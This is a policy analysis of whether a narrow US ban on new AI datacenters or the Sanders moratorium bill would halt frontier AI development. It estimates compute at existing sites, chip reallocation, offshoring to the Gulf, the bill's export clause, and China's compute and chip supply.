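Suppose Anthropic used the whole New Carlisle site, which has about a gigawatt of power, for one training run lasting five months (150 days, or about 13 million seconds). An H100 can do up to 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, according to *Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis. The run would then use:

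818,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 12,960,000 ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP

xAI's Grok 4 had the largest training run with a published estimate, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI. The New Carlisle run would be about 13 times that size, and the site could do as much computation as Grok 4's training run in 12 days. If Anthropic used more precise 16-bit numbers, the chips would be about half as fast and the run would be only about six times the size of Grok 4's. At Colossus 2, a five-month run with 8-bit numbers would be about 23 times the size of Grok 4's.

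A ban on new sites would leave companies able to train with far more compute than any developer is known to have used. But the training compute of frontier models has grown about 5x a year since 2020. If that trend continued, the largest training run finishing in mid-2027 would use roughly 25 times as much compute as Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. One existing site could keep a company on the trend for about half a year after that. To stay on it any longer, the company would need more hardware or a longer run.

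Even the whole American stock of AI chips could sustain the trend only until about mid-2029. If all 38 million H100e worked on a single training run for five months, the run would use almost 600 times as much compute as Grok 4's, the level the trend would reach by then. No company could assemble such a run, since it would have to take over every AI chip in the country.

A company could also train for longer. Developers normally avoid very long runs because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods and still finish first. If new chips stopped arriving, the rival would lose part of that advantage. A two-year training run at New Carlisle would be about 60 times the size of Grok 4's, but it would occupy the site and commit the company to methods that might soon be out of date.

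These figures don't show whether the resulting model would be superintelligent. With current methods, New Carlisle is already big enough if superintelligence needs ten times the compute of Grok 4, but if it needs 10,000 times Grok 4's compute, all the chips in the country would fall short until algorithms improved. The calculation also leaves out the compute needed for experiments before such a run.

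Running a superintelligence would probably be less of an obstacle than training it. Suppose a model performs 2 × 10¹³ operations per token (a word or part of a word), and that utilization is only 3 percent because chips running models spend much of their time fetching data from memory. New Carlisle could then run about 24,000 copies at once, each writing 100 tokens per second. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Leahy and Alfour worry about existing datacenters.

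### Taking chips from customers

AI companies use only part of their compute to develop AI. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. It could therefore roughly double its research compute by turning away every customer, but that is no more than it has been gaining from new hardware every six months.

Moving compute from customers to research would be very expensive. By May 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion, and its compute spending had reportedly risen to about $6 billion a quarter, according to Epoch AI. If half of its compute served customers, as at OpenAI, and revenue fell in proportion, moving half of that customer compute to research would give Anthropic 50 percent more compute for research. It would also reduce revenue by about $22 billion a year, nearly as much as Anthropic was spending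 on all its compute.

Investors might cover the loss for a while if they thought superintelligence was close. But a ban would make chips scarcer, so companies could charge customers more for the same service and would lose more revenue by turning them away.

Microsoft and Amazon use some of their chips to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and the developers may also be unable to reassign those chips.

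Developers could gain more by taking over chips that other companies use. The five leading developers together probably had less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic had only 15 to 20 percent between them. Much of the rest is used to recommend videos, choose advertisements, run open-weight models or serve smaller AI companies. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business and, by outside estimates from mid-2025, about half of Meta's went to recommendation systems. Both companies could give their AI labs much more compute without installing new chips.

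OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay for any additional compute. Anthropic has agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. That is at most $50,000 a year per H100e. Another million H100e at that price could cost $50 billion a year, which is what OpenAI planned to spend on compute in all of 2026.

In theory, OpenAI and Anthropic could increase their available compute about fivefold by taking over everyone else's chips, and tenfold if they also stopped serving customers. OpenAI's compute has been growing about 4x a year, so a tenfold increase would replace about 20 months of that growth. The actual increase would be smaller, because other users would bid for chips too and some would refuse to sell.

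Neither law would prevent any of this, since both leave companies free to decide how to use existing chips. This makes the longest delays in the forecasting models less credible. In the AI Futures Project's runs, a developer's compute stops growing on the day of the halt, but under a real ban, the leading developers could keep adding compute for perhaps another year by taking it from other users.

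### Joining sites together

A company with several datacenters could use them all for one training run. Each site would hold a copy of the model and train it on different data, and the sites would regularly combine what their copies had learned.

Training one model across several datacenters is difficult because of the amount of data that has to travel between them. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters and each takes up two bytes. A full set of adjustments is then two terabytes, which takes 16 seconds to send over a link that carries one terabit per second. If each training step took ten seconds and the sites exchanged adjustments after every step, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. If the sites exchanged adjustments every hundred steps, the chips would wait less than 2 percent of the time, but the copies of the model would diverge between exchanges and might learn less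 from the same data.

Companies have already done this to some extent. Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model across more than one datacenter in 2023.

The five sites in the table have about 4.9 million H100e in total, 3.3 times as many as Colossus 2 alone. But they have five different owners, most of whom compete with one another, so it is more likely that one company would link the sites it already owns or rents. The gain would depend on how widely that company's chips are scattered.

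Joining sites only helps with runs that are too big for one site. Researchers can already spread small experiments over as many sites as they like. Experiments and other research used most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

The narrow ban would allow companies to link sites. The Sanders bill would too if the cables and switches were already in place, but new network equipment inside a datacenter might count as an upgrade. The U.S. Senate text counts connected sites under common control as one datacenter, so a court might treat two distant sites linked by fiber as one. That ruling would keep companies from avoiding the 20-megawatt limit by building many small sites and training across them.

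### Unfinished sites and newer chips

The narrow ban and the Sanders bill differ most on hardware that hasn't been installed yet.

Many of the largest datacenters are still growing. Epoch AI expects Amazon's New Carlisle site to grow from 1,037 megawatts to 1,925 by 2028, and Colossus 2 from 1,246 to 1,531 by 2027. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, which would make it the largest. OpenAI's Stargate site in New Mexico and Meta's Hyperion should each pass 1,600 megawatts that year. Epoch AI lists planned sites only when construction has started, so builders could finish all five under the narrow ban. Finishing them would add as much as 6.8 gigawatts, equal to more than two fifths of the 15.7 gigawatts at all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks worldwide.

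The Sanders bill would stop this work on the day it became law. It would probably also keep companies from installing chips they had already bought. Of the roughly 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, about 12 to 16 million were running, depending on how long installation takes. The rest were still being delivered or set up, and it would be hard to argue that putting them into service isn't construction or upgrading.

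Even after the last permitted site is finished, the narrow ban would let operators replace old chips with faster ones that use the same amount of power. Two sets of trends suggest how much they would gain. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) examined 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that their performance doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every year, so performance per watt rose by about 1.26x a year. Since 2024, the compute of the largest single datacenter has doubled every seven months and, according to Epoch AI, the record for power has doubled every ten months, which implies growth in performance per watt of about 1.43x a year.

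Operators with older chips could gain more at first from replacing them. Amazon's New Carlisle site has 790 H100e per megawatt, while Abilene has 1,240. Refitting New Carlisle to match Abilene would give it about 57 percent more compute with no extra power, although the newer hardware might need different racks and cooling.

*American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, found that chip production had come to limit how fast companies could add compute. A narrow ban would ease the current chip shortage for existing American datacenters, because some chips intended for new ones would instead replace older chips there. Others would go abroad.

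The table compares how American compute might grow under each law, from a starting value of 1. It leaves out unfinished sites, which would raise the figures for the narrow ban in the early years.

| Case | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No ban, growth stays at 2.6x a year | 2.6 | 18 | 119 |
| Narrow ban, chips improve 1.43x a year | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Narrow ban, chips improve 1.26x a year | 1.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
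| Sanders bill, operators replace failed chips like for like | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sanders bill, 9 percent of chips fail each year and nobody replaces them | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.6 |

The top row is probably too high. AI companies and their suppliers will spend close to $1 trillion on chips and datacenters in 2026, and Epoch AI doubts that compute can keep growing at recent rates unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

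The start date of a freeze also matters a great deal. If the stock of chips grows 2.6x a year, chips less than a year old always make up about 60 percent of it. Each year Congress spent debating the Sanders bill would leave companies with 2.6 times as much compute when the freeze began, and the debate would give them a reason to build faster.

### When chips fail

The Sanders bill does not say whether an operator may replace a broken chip. Swapping it for an identical one is a repair in the ordinary sense of the word, but manufacturers stop making old models, so after a few years the only available replacement might be faster. Operators could buy spares before the law took effect, or take working chips out of some servers to keep others running.

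A frozen stock of chips would shrink at an uncertain rate. AI hardware generally lasts several years, but the exact lifetimes are controversial, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. Meta reported that while it trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faulty chips or faulty chip memory interrupted the run 220 times in 54 days, or about 9 faults a year for every 100 chips. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart or a repair, so the rate of permanent failure should be lower, unless chips fail more often as they age.

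Whether or not the law let operators replace failed chips, compute would change little compared with the 160 percent that the industry has been adding each year. If 9 percent of chips failed each year and the law forbade replacing them, compute would fall by 9 percent in the first year. If operators could replace each failed chip with one that was 2.3 times as fast, compute would rise by about 12 percent.

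A generous repair rule could still be abused, because an operator might declare working chips broken in order to install better ones.

### Getting more out of the same model

Developers can also improve the instructions, tools and automatic checks around a model without changing the model or the chips. The program that ties these together, called a harness, lets the model work through a task in many steps. Much of this work consists of writing text files and short programs, which building inspections would not detect. Some people who favor a moratorium consider this a large gap in the policy.

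Some evidence suggests that better harnesses and prompts can improve a model's performance without changing the model itself. On tests of programming ability such as SWE-bench and TerminalBench, the same model can get very different scores with different harnesses. In early tests, instructions that people had written for a particular kind of task raised success rates by about 16 percentage points. One researcher got the top score on ARC, a set of abstract puzzles, mainly by searching for better prompts.

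Checking is the easiest of these methods to analyze. Suppose a model succeeds at a task half the time, each attempt is independent, and a program can reliably detect success. The success rate is then 75 percent with up to two attempts and 97 percent with up to five. So a developer with a good checker can make a model more reliable by using more inference compute. Software tests and mathematical proof checkers are checkers of this kind, but nobody has a program that can determine whether a business strategy or a new research direction is good.

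The same people doubt that these gains would continue for long, because the biggest improvements may come first and teams of AI agents, which have been chaotic in practice, may not work well until the models themselves improve. They suggest that all the gains together might make a fixed model 2 to 3 times as capable rather than 10 times. That figure is a guess with no clear unit, since a model that already passes half of a test cannot do three times as well on it.

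Harnesses and repeated attempts also use a lot of inference compute, so a hardware freeze would limit them too. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while ordinary compute capacity had grown only 2.6x. The agent figure measures the chips, not the tools around a model, but it suggests that recent chips suit agents much better than their speed alone implies. Operators could keep installing these chips under the narrow ban, but under the Sanders bill they would lose more of their expected growth in agent work than in raw computing speed.

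Cheaper models would make up for part of that loss. According to Epoch AI, the cost of inference at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Some of that drop comes from better chips and lower profit margins, which a frozen site could not count on. But suppose better models and software alone let a site make nine times as many attempts at a problem. If the model solves the problem once in a hundred tries, going from 10 attempts to 90 raises the chance of solving it at least once from about 10 percent to 60 percent. If the model can't solve it at all, more attempts won't help, and the developer has to train a better model.

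## Whether construction would move abroad

A company that needed more hardware than its American sites could hold might build in another country. Leahy and Alfour expect AI companies to "simply move ASI development abroad", to places such as the United Arab Emirates or China. The narrow ban would let them move and take American chips with them. The Sanders bill would try to keep the chips from leaving.

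### The bidding-war story

Leahy and Alfour's evidence is the story about Greg Brockman, which Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in a New Yorker profile of Sam Altman. Landymore's *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched “Insane” Plan* dates the events to 2017. Page Hedley, an OpenAI policy and ethics adviser, had suggested an international AI safety body to avoid an arms race. Brockman reportedly proposed that OpenAI make money by playing world powers, including China and Russia, against one another. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and now at Anthropic, described the idea as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation has to fund OpenAI because refusing would be dangerous.

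OpenAI disputes this. It called the New Yorker's description "ridiculous" and said people had only discussed, at a high level, ways to encourage cooperation between nations, according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan to pit world leaders*. The New Yorker says it reviewed documents from the time, and that executives liked the plan but dropped it after employees talked about quitting. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher OpenAI fired in 2024, had already told a similar story on a podcast, according to Futurism. He joined the company years after 2017, so he presumably heard it from others.

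Leahy and Alfour write that Brockman floated "doing just this", meaning a move abroad, but the published accounts are about who would fund OpenAI and buy its technology, and don't mention where it would put its computers. Even if every detail is true, the story shows at most that a senior executive was willing to deal with rival governments and that his staff could stop him.

OpenAI's current business in the Gulf is better evidence. In November 2026 it signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing taking part in a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion (Lee, 2026, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*). If a ban passed, OpenAI would already have ties to a possible host country.

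### What US companies are building abroad

The largest of these projects is a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, leads the project with American partners. Construction of the first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, began in 2025. The cluster's first 200-megawatt section was due to start running in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). This section was almost finished in October, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*.

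Two hundred megawatts is about a sixth of the power at Colossus 2. If the site has as many chips per megawatt as Abilene, 200 megawatts will power about 250,000 H100 equivalents, enough for a five-month training run about four times as large as Grok 4's. The full gigawatt could support a run about 19 times as large as Grok 4's.

The war with Iran has made plans for the rest of the campus less certain. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon datacenters in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times reported in September that officials were redesigning the later phases as a network of smaller sites, some of them underground, with air defenses. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Spreading the hardware across smaller sites would protect it but make it harder to use for one large training run.

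US companies announced several other foreign projects in 2025:

- In Saudi Arabia, xAI planned a 500-megawatt datacenter with Humain, a state-backed AI company.
- In India, Google promised $15 billion over five years for a gigawatt-scale site at Visakhapatnam.
- In Norway, OpenAI and its partners planned a site near Narvik that would start at 230 megawatts.
- In the United Kingdom, OpenAI planned to begin with up to 8,000 Nvidia chips.

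Announced capacity is a poor guide to what companies will build, and Europe in particular has built little so far. Its major publicly reported AI datacenters together appear to have less computing power than New Carlisle alone, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The European Union wants up to five large sites with about 100,000 AI chips each, but more than a year after it announced the program, construction had not begun on any of them.

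### How long a move would take

Phillips-Robins and colleagues used completed and announced projects to estimate how long a major developer needs to get from project approval to running chips. Their estimates exclude the search for land and the early planning permits, and don't account for the war.

| Country | Months from approval to running chips | Compared with the United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
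| United Arab Emirates | 22 | 2 months sooner |
| United States | 24 | |
| United Kingdom | 34 | 10 months later |
| South Korea | 40 | 16 months later |
| Germany | 42 | 18 months later |

Suppose a ban passed just as a company was about to start a site in Texas that would have taken about two years to build. Building in the UAE instead would delay the company only by the months it spent finding land and negotiating, while building in Britain would add about ten months to that delay. The narrow ban would also let the company finish its half-built American sites, some of which will keep growing until 2028, so it would have new capacity at home while it built abroad.

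The cost of moving would be small too. IT equipment makes up about 80 percent of a datacenter's capital cost, and its price is similar everywhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modeled the profits of a 100-megawatt site over 12 years and found that, without the war, it would be worth about 3.5 percent more in the UAE than in the United States. A short war would leave it worth about 1.7 percent less than an American site, and a long one about 7.8 percent less. The gap in a long war may be larger, because the model assumes that insurance would cost 1 percent of the investment each year, but by one estimate the price of war cover in the Gulf had jumped to 5 percent of the insured value.

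In the same model, each year of delay reduces the value of an American site by about 5.5 percent. A company that expected Congress to lift the ban after one year might choose to wait rather than build in a war zone, but it would do better to move if it expected the ban to last two years or more. A ban that seemed likely to last longer would therefore push more construction abroad. Companies racing for superintelligence would probably move even sooner, because they care about more than the profits of one site.

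### Whether other countries have room

Replacing all American construction would be much harder than replacing one site. By the rough figures given earlier, AI hardware in the United States draws about 22 gigawatts. If that has been doubling every year, US companies added about 11 gigawatts in 2026, so the 5-gigawatt Emirati campus would replace less than half a year of American growth. At full size, the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

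The other Gulf states can't make up the difference. AI datacenters worldwide will probably need more than 100 gigawatts by 2030, which is about 876 terawatt-hours a year if they run constantly. The Gulf countries together generated just over 800 terawatt-hours in 2023, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. India generated about 1,900, but it builds slowly. A typical power line between Indian states takes 30 to 36 months to build, and disputes over land often add years. Colt, an American company, opened a 100-megawatt datacenter in Mumbai six years after buying the land. In Britain, some companies have waited ten years or more to add power to the grid.

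Developers can avoid the grid by generating electricity on site, usually with gas turbines. But large turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive, and GE Vernova, one of the biggest manufacturers, has sold out through 2028. An American ban would free some turbines ordered for American sites. Not all of them would be useful abroad, because the American grid runs at 60 hertz and grids in the UAE and Europe run at 50.

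These limits would slow the growth of the world's total compute. They would do less to stop any one developer from getting a site big enough for a very large training run. A gigawatt or two of datacenter capacity in the Gulf could match all the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The narrow ban would probably make compute scarcer and more expensive, but a company close to superintelligence could outbid others for the capacity built abroad.

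### Places that have already restricted datacenters

Singapore stopped approving new datacenters in 2019, mainly because they were using too much of its electricity, and began accepting applications again in 2022. During and after the pause, developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across a narrow strait. By one industry count, Johor's capacity grew from about 10 megawatts in 2021 to more than 1,300 in 2024, though the 2024 figure includes sites still under construction or only planned. Singapore had about 1,400 megawatts by then.

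Johor's growth is the best precedent for construction moving abroad, but Singapore's pause on new datacenters explains only part of it. Most of the growth came after Singapore ended the pause, when the AI boom was raising demand everywhere, and Johor also had cheaper land and power. The move was also slow, and two years into the pause Johor still had almost no datacenter capacity. In 2024, Johor reported rejecting nearly 30 percent of datacenter applications because of concerns about water and electricity.

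Datacenter capacity can keep growing when a government restricts only new sites, as it did in Ireland. From late 2021 the Irish grid operator effectively stopped offering connections to new datacenters around Dublin. Developers who already had contracts kept building and filling their sites, and datacenters' share of Irish electricity use rose from 14 percent in 2021 to 22 percent in 2024. The narrow ban would leave American companies with a similar backlog of sites to build and fill.

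The Netherlands froze permits for the largest datacenters in 2022 and afterwards allowed them mainly in two northern areas. Meta gave up its plan for a huge site at Zeewolde that year. Germany has no ban, but its grid is so congested that some developers are reportedly turning to Belgium.

Most of these datacenters handled ordinary cloud computing, which often has to be near its customers so that websites and payments respond quickly. That is one reason companies that couldn't build in Singapore built nearby. Training a model doesn't require fast responses to customers, so an AI company can do it on another continent. In that respect, frontier AI could move more easily than the precedents suggest.

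In other respects, construction would be harder to move. Everything developers had built, started or planned in Johor by 2024 was about as large as a single site, Colossus 2. A frontier site also needs hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which come from a few suppliers within reach of American law. The United States could therefore stop other countries from buying most of the best AI chips, whereas Singapore had no power to stop Johor from buying servers.

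### The bill's export clause

The moratorium in the Sanders bill doesn't mention foreign sites, and courts generally presume that American laws apply only within the United States. An American company could therefore still own a datacenter in Abu Dhabi, but Section 4 of the bill would deprive that datacenter of new hardware.

Under the U.S. Senate text, the Secretary of Commerce would have to prohibit exports from the United States, reexports and in-country transfers of hardware for AI datacenters or for training or running AI models "at scale". A reexport sends hardware from one foreign country to another, and an in-country transfer gives it a new user or use within the same foreign country. The hardware includes chips and anything that contains them, such as computers, networking equipment and storage.

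A country is exempt from the export prohibition if it has laws comparable to those that would end the American moratorium. Few countries, if any, appear to have such laws, which would have to cover subjects ranging from product approval to union jobs. Unless the Commerce Department interpreted "comparable" loosely, the clause would amount to a worldwide ban on exporting American AI hardware.

American control over the chip industry would make such a ban effective. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips and could ship them directly to Abu Dhabi. US export law can still cover these chips through the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to foreign-made goods that depend on certain American technology, software or factory equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some of these. A company that broke the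 rule would risk losing access to American suppliers.

The bill doesn't mention this rule, so Commerce would have to write regulations that extend it to friendly countries such as Norway and Britain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a similar rule that required licenses for advanced AI chips in most of the world, with exceptions for close allies. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply.

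The US government already has some of this power without the bill. According to The Straits Times, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in OpenAI's Stargate datacenters in the United States in order to get Nvidia chips. Even under a narrow ban, a president who wanted to stop companies from moving to the Gulf could refuse the export licenses. President Trump has granted them instead, and the narrow ban would not require him or his successors to refuse them.

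### What the clause leaves open

The clause would not affect foreign chips that stay where they are and keep the same users and uses. If 28 percent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States, and about half of that is in China, roughly 7 million H100e would be in other foreign countries at the end of 2026. That is more than the five leading developers were using together a year earlier. Those developers already use some of this compute, and other customers use most of the rest, but an AI company could outbid those customers. American regulators have generally not treated using a chip over the internet as an export, and the bill doesn't address such use. The Commerce Department might argue that a new tenant counts as a new end user, which would make renting an in-country transfer, but a court might disagree.

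Companies could also ship chips to foreign warehouses during the months Congress spent debating the bill. If a company later installed its own chips for the purpose it had declared when it bought them, there might be no transfer for Commerce to prohibit. Stockpiling would be expensive because chips lose value while they sit idle, but it would give the company a supply that the ban couldn't restrict.

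People, algorithms and trained models could also leave, because section 4 covers only hardware. A company could send a trained model to a site in Norway and move its research staff there. Foreign factories could make AI chips without American technology, as China is trying to do. The bill does not cover chipmaking machines, because they are used in factories rather than datacenters, but separate rules already restrict their sale to China.

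The bill defines an AI datacenter only for the section that contains the moratorium, so the term is undefined in the export section. The reference to training or running models "at scale" would probably fill the gap. The bill also doesn't explain how to judge whether a foreign law is comparable. A Secretary of Commerce who wanted to help the chip industry might therefore approve many countries, and opponents would have to challenge the decisions in court.

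The export clause also has no end date of its own. Congress could pass all the required laws and resume construction at home while the ban on sales to other countries continued. That would strengthen the bill against offshoring, but it would also give allied governments a reason to oppose the bill from the start.

### How well chip controls have worked

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and companies have found ways around the rules. Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the limits, and officials tightened the limits a year later. Smugglers bought restricted chips through shell companies and resellers in third countries. Chinese companies also rented chips in foreign datacenters, which the rules mostly allowed.

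A worldwide prohibition would close some of these smuggling routes. Smugglers can now buy chips legally in one country and send them to another, but under the Sanders bill very few countries could buy them for AI. Large sites would also be difficult to supply in secret. Smugglers can hide a few thousand chips in ordinary freight, but a site like Stargate UAE would need roughly half a million at its full gigawatt, and satellites could see its power supply.

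Export controls covering almost every country would also be harder to enforce than the current controls on China. Those work partly because the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan cooperate, but the broader controls would stop those countries' own companies from buying. The Commerce Department would also have to check how buyers in almost every country used their hardware, since the same servers can run a bank's systems or train an AI model. Chipmakers would have lost most of their AI customers at home and abroad at once, giving them a strong incentive to look for gaps in the rules.

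Offshoring is therefore a strong objection to the narrow ban. Moving would cost companies little, the largest foreign site is already under construction, and they could equip sites abroad with American chips. It is a weaker objection to the Sanders bill, whose export clause would leave companies competing for the chips already abroad and whatever they could stockpile or smuggle. Chipmakers and allied governments would work harder to remove that clause than any other, and if Congress passed the moratorium without it, companies could build abroad much as they could under the narrow ban.

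### Datacenters in orbit

Datacenters on satellites might escape both laws. The U.S. Senate text describes a datacenter as buildings, equipment and "other stationary items" on a site, which doesn't fit a satellite. The export clause might not cover satellites either, because current U.S. regulations don't treat a launch into space as an export.

In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission for permission to operate up to a million satellites as datacenters. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and in November 2025 a startup called Starcloud put a single H100 chip into orbit. These projects are a long way from a frontier training site. Sunlight in orbit delivers about 1,360 watts per square meter, so panels that convert 30 percent of it into electricity would have to cover about 3 square kilometers to match Colossus 2's power. The satellites would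 also need large radiators, because space has no air or water to carry heat away, and they would need fast links between them to train one model.

Orbital datacenters could matter more if a ban lasted into the 2030s and launches became much cheaper. Congress would find them easier to restrict than datacenters in other countries, since American companies already need federal licenses to launch rockets and operate satellites.

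## Whether China or another country would get there instead

An American ban would leave foreign developers free to continue, so Leahy and Alfour conclude that it could not prevent superintelligence. Their conclusion assumes that developers in other countries, above all China, would keep working on advanced AI and could reach superintelligence without the United States. Whether they could depends on their chips, how far behind they are, and how much of their progress comes from American work.

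Chinese developers would almost certainly keep working toward superintelligence. Leahy and Alfour point to Alibaba, the Chinese internet company that makes the Qwen models and openly pursues superintelligence. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference in September 2025 that human-level AI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Wu was also promoting Alibaba's cloud business, so the speech is better evidence of the company's ambition than of its ability.

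In June 2026, Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the best American model, in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs the Chinese developer Z.ai, replied that it "won't take that long", according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. But matching Fable is much easier than building the first superintelligence.

### How much compute China has

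People on both sides of the debate cite a fivefold American lead in compute in June 2025. The figure probably comes from Epoch AI's May 2025 estimate that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent, based on the 500 systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used Epoch AI's data, warned that the Chinese figures include only verified systems and are therefore lower bounds, so the true lead may have been smaller.

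Epoch AI's more recent figures, published in October 2026, are based on customs and production records. The United States has 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 and China has about 10 percent, including chips that China makes itself, which is a lead of about seven to one. The gap is widening. The American share of new compute was 60 to 63 percent a year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*.

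These shares are based on where chips are located, but Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that China has access to 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and will have 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The estimate includes rented, imported, smuggled and Chinese-made chips. If the American stock reaches 38 million by the end of 2026, as the earlier growth rate implies, the United States will have about eight times as much compute as China. The institute's ratio of 16 to 1 is for training compute.

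All the Chinese totals are uncertain. In April 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk published two estimates of about 2.8 million H100e. *How Much Compute Does China Have?* added up the chips China could have obtained, and its author was confident only that the total was right to within a factor of ten. A companion article estimated that China's AI services and training needed about 558,000 H100e, and reached 2.8 million by assuming that 20 percent of China's chips are working at any given moment. Assuming 10 percent would give 5.6 million, and assuming 30 percent would give 1.9 million. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

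China has far less trouble with buildings and electricity. Lacalle expects Chinese datacenter capacity of all kinds to grow from 32 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 40 at the end of 2026 and more than 60 by 2030. Chinese builders can finish a 100-megawatt site in under 12 months, about half the time American builders need. China also opened 78 gigawatts of coal power in 2025.

Filling the buildings with good chips is harder. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reports that Huawei's large AI datacenter at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100e and uses 170 megawatts. In early November, Epoch AI put Horinger's compute at 7 percent of Colossus 2's, and Horinger uses about two and a half times as much power per H100e. Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports that the Chinese company Envision opened a campus in the same region in August 2026,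 with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. At Horinger's efficiency, Envision would need about 950,000 H100e to fill it, more than Huawei will make in all of 2026.

### How long a frozen lead would last

Suppose American compute stopped growing and China's kept multiplying by the same factor each year. China would catch up after this many years:

years to parity = ln(lead) / ln(yearly growth factor)

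A fivefold lead would last about 2.3 years if China doubled its compute every year, and about 1.5 years if China tripled it every year. The table also includes the eightfold lead in total compute and the sixteenfold lead in training compute.

| China's yearly growth | Fivefold lead | Eightfold lead | Sixteenfold lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3x | 1.5 years | 1.9 years | 2.5 years |
| 2x | 2.3 years | 3.0 years | 4.0 years |
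| 1.5x | 4.0 years | 5.1 years | 6.8 years |

Tripling is faster than any published growth figure. China's industry ministry reported that the country's AI computing capacity rose 146 percent, or about 2.5x, in a year, according to Lacalle. The market research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur expect growth of 88 percent in 2026 and an average of 50 percent a year from 2025 to 2030, according to Global Times. The Institute for Progress forecast implies growth of 1.9x from 2026 to 2027.

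The formula describes a complete freeze, which is roughly what the Sanders bill would impose. Under the narrow ban, operators could keep installing better chips, and American compute might grow by a factor of 1.26 to 1.43 a year. If China doubled its compute every year, an eightfold American lead would last about four and a half to six years, instead of three under a complete freeze.

Parity in compute matters because, with equally good algorithms, the country with more compute should reach any given capability first. American companies could still build superintelligence before China if it takes less compute than they have when a freeze begins. If it takes much more, China would have to pass the American level and keep adding compute. A freeze would therefore help China build superintelligence first mainly if it were several years away.

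National totals can be misleading, however, because a single developer has to do the training. American compute is divided among competing companies, while the Chinese government could order its companies to pool theirs. Pooling might not help China much at first. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, and if its compute continued to grow 4x per year, it would end 2026 with more than the 4.6 million available to all of China.

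### Whether China can get enough chips

At present output, China can't keep doubling its compute using only its own chips. Huawei, its leading chip designer, will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia will make 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's entire output would increase a stock equivalent to 4.6 million H100s by only 19 percent.

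A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to AI chips, limits Huawei's chip production more than anything else. The United States has banned sales of this memory to China since December 2024. The Chinese manufacturer CXMT has begun making a generation of it that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to Hindustan Times. Most of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 use stockpiled or smuggled memory, or slower substitutes.

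Export controls also deny China the machines that print the smallest transistors. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to keep a roughly twofold advantage in transistor density through 2030. Huawei can partly compensate by putting more silicon in each chip and connecting more chips, but larger packages are harder to make without defects.

If Huawei doubled its output every year from 2026 and China got no other chips, China would have about 31 million H100e at the end of 2030 and would pass a frozen American stock of 38 million early in 2031. Huawei may grow more slowly than that. Epoch AI thinks its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it used only Chinese memory. If Nvidia's output grew 2.5x a year, the recent rate for AI chips worldwide, 1 percent would be about 1.4 million H100e in 2028, less than half of what annual doubling would give. Other Chinese chipmakers would add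 some chips to Huawei's total.

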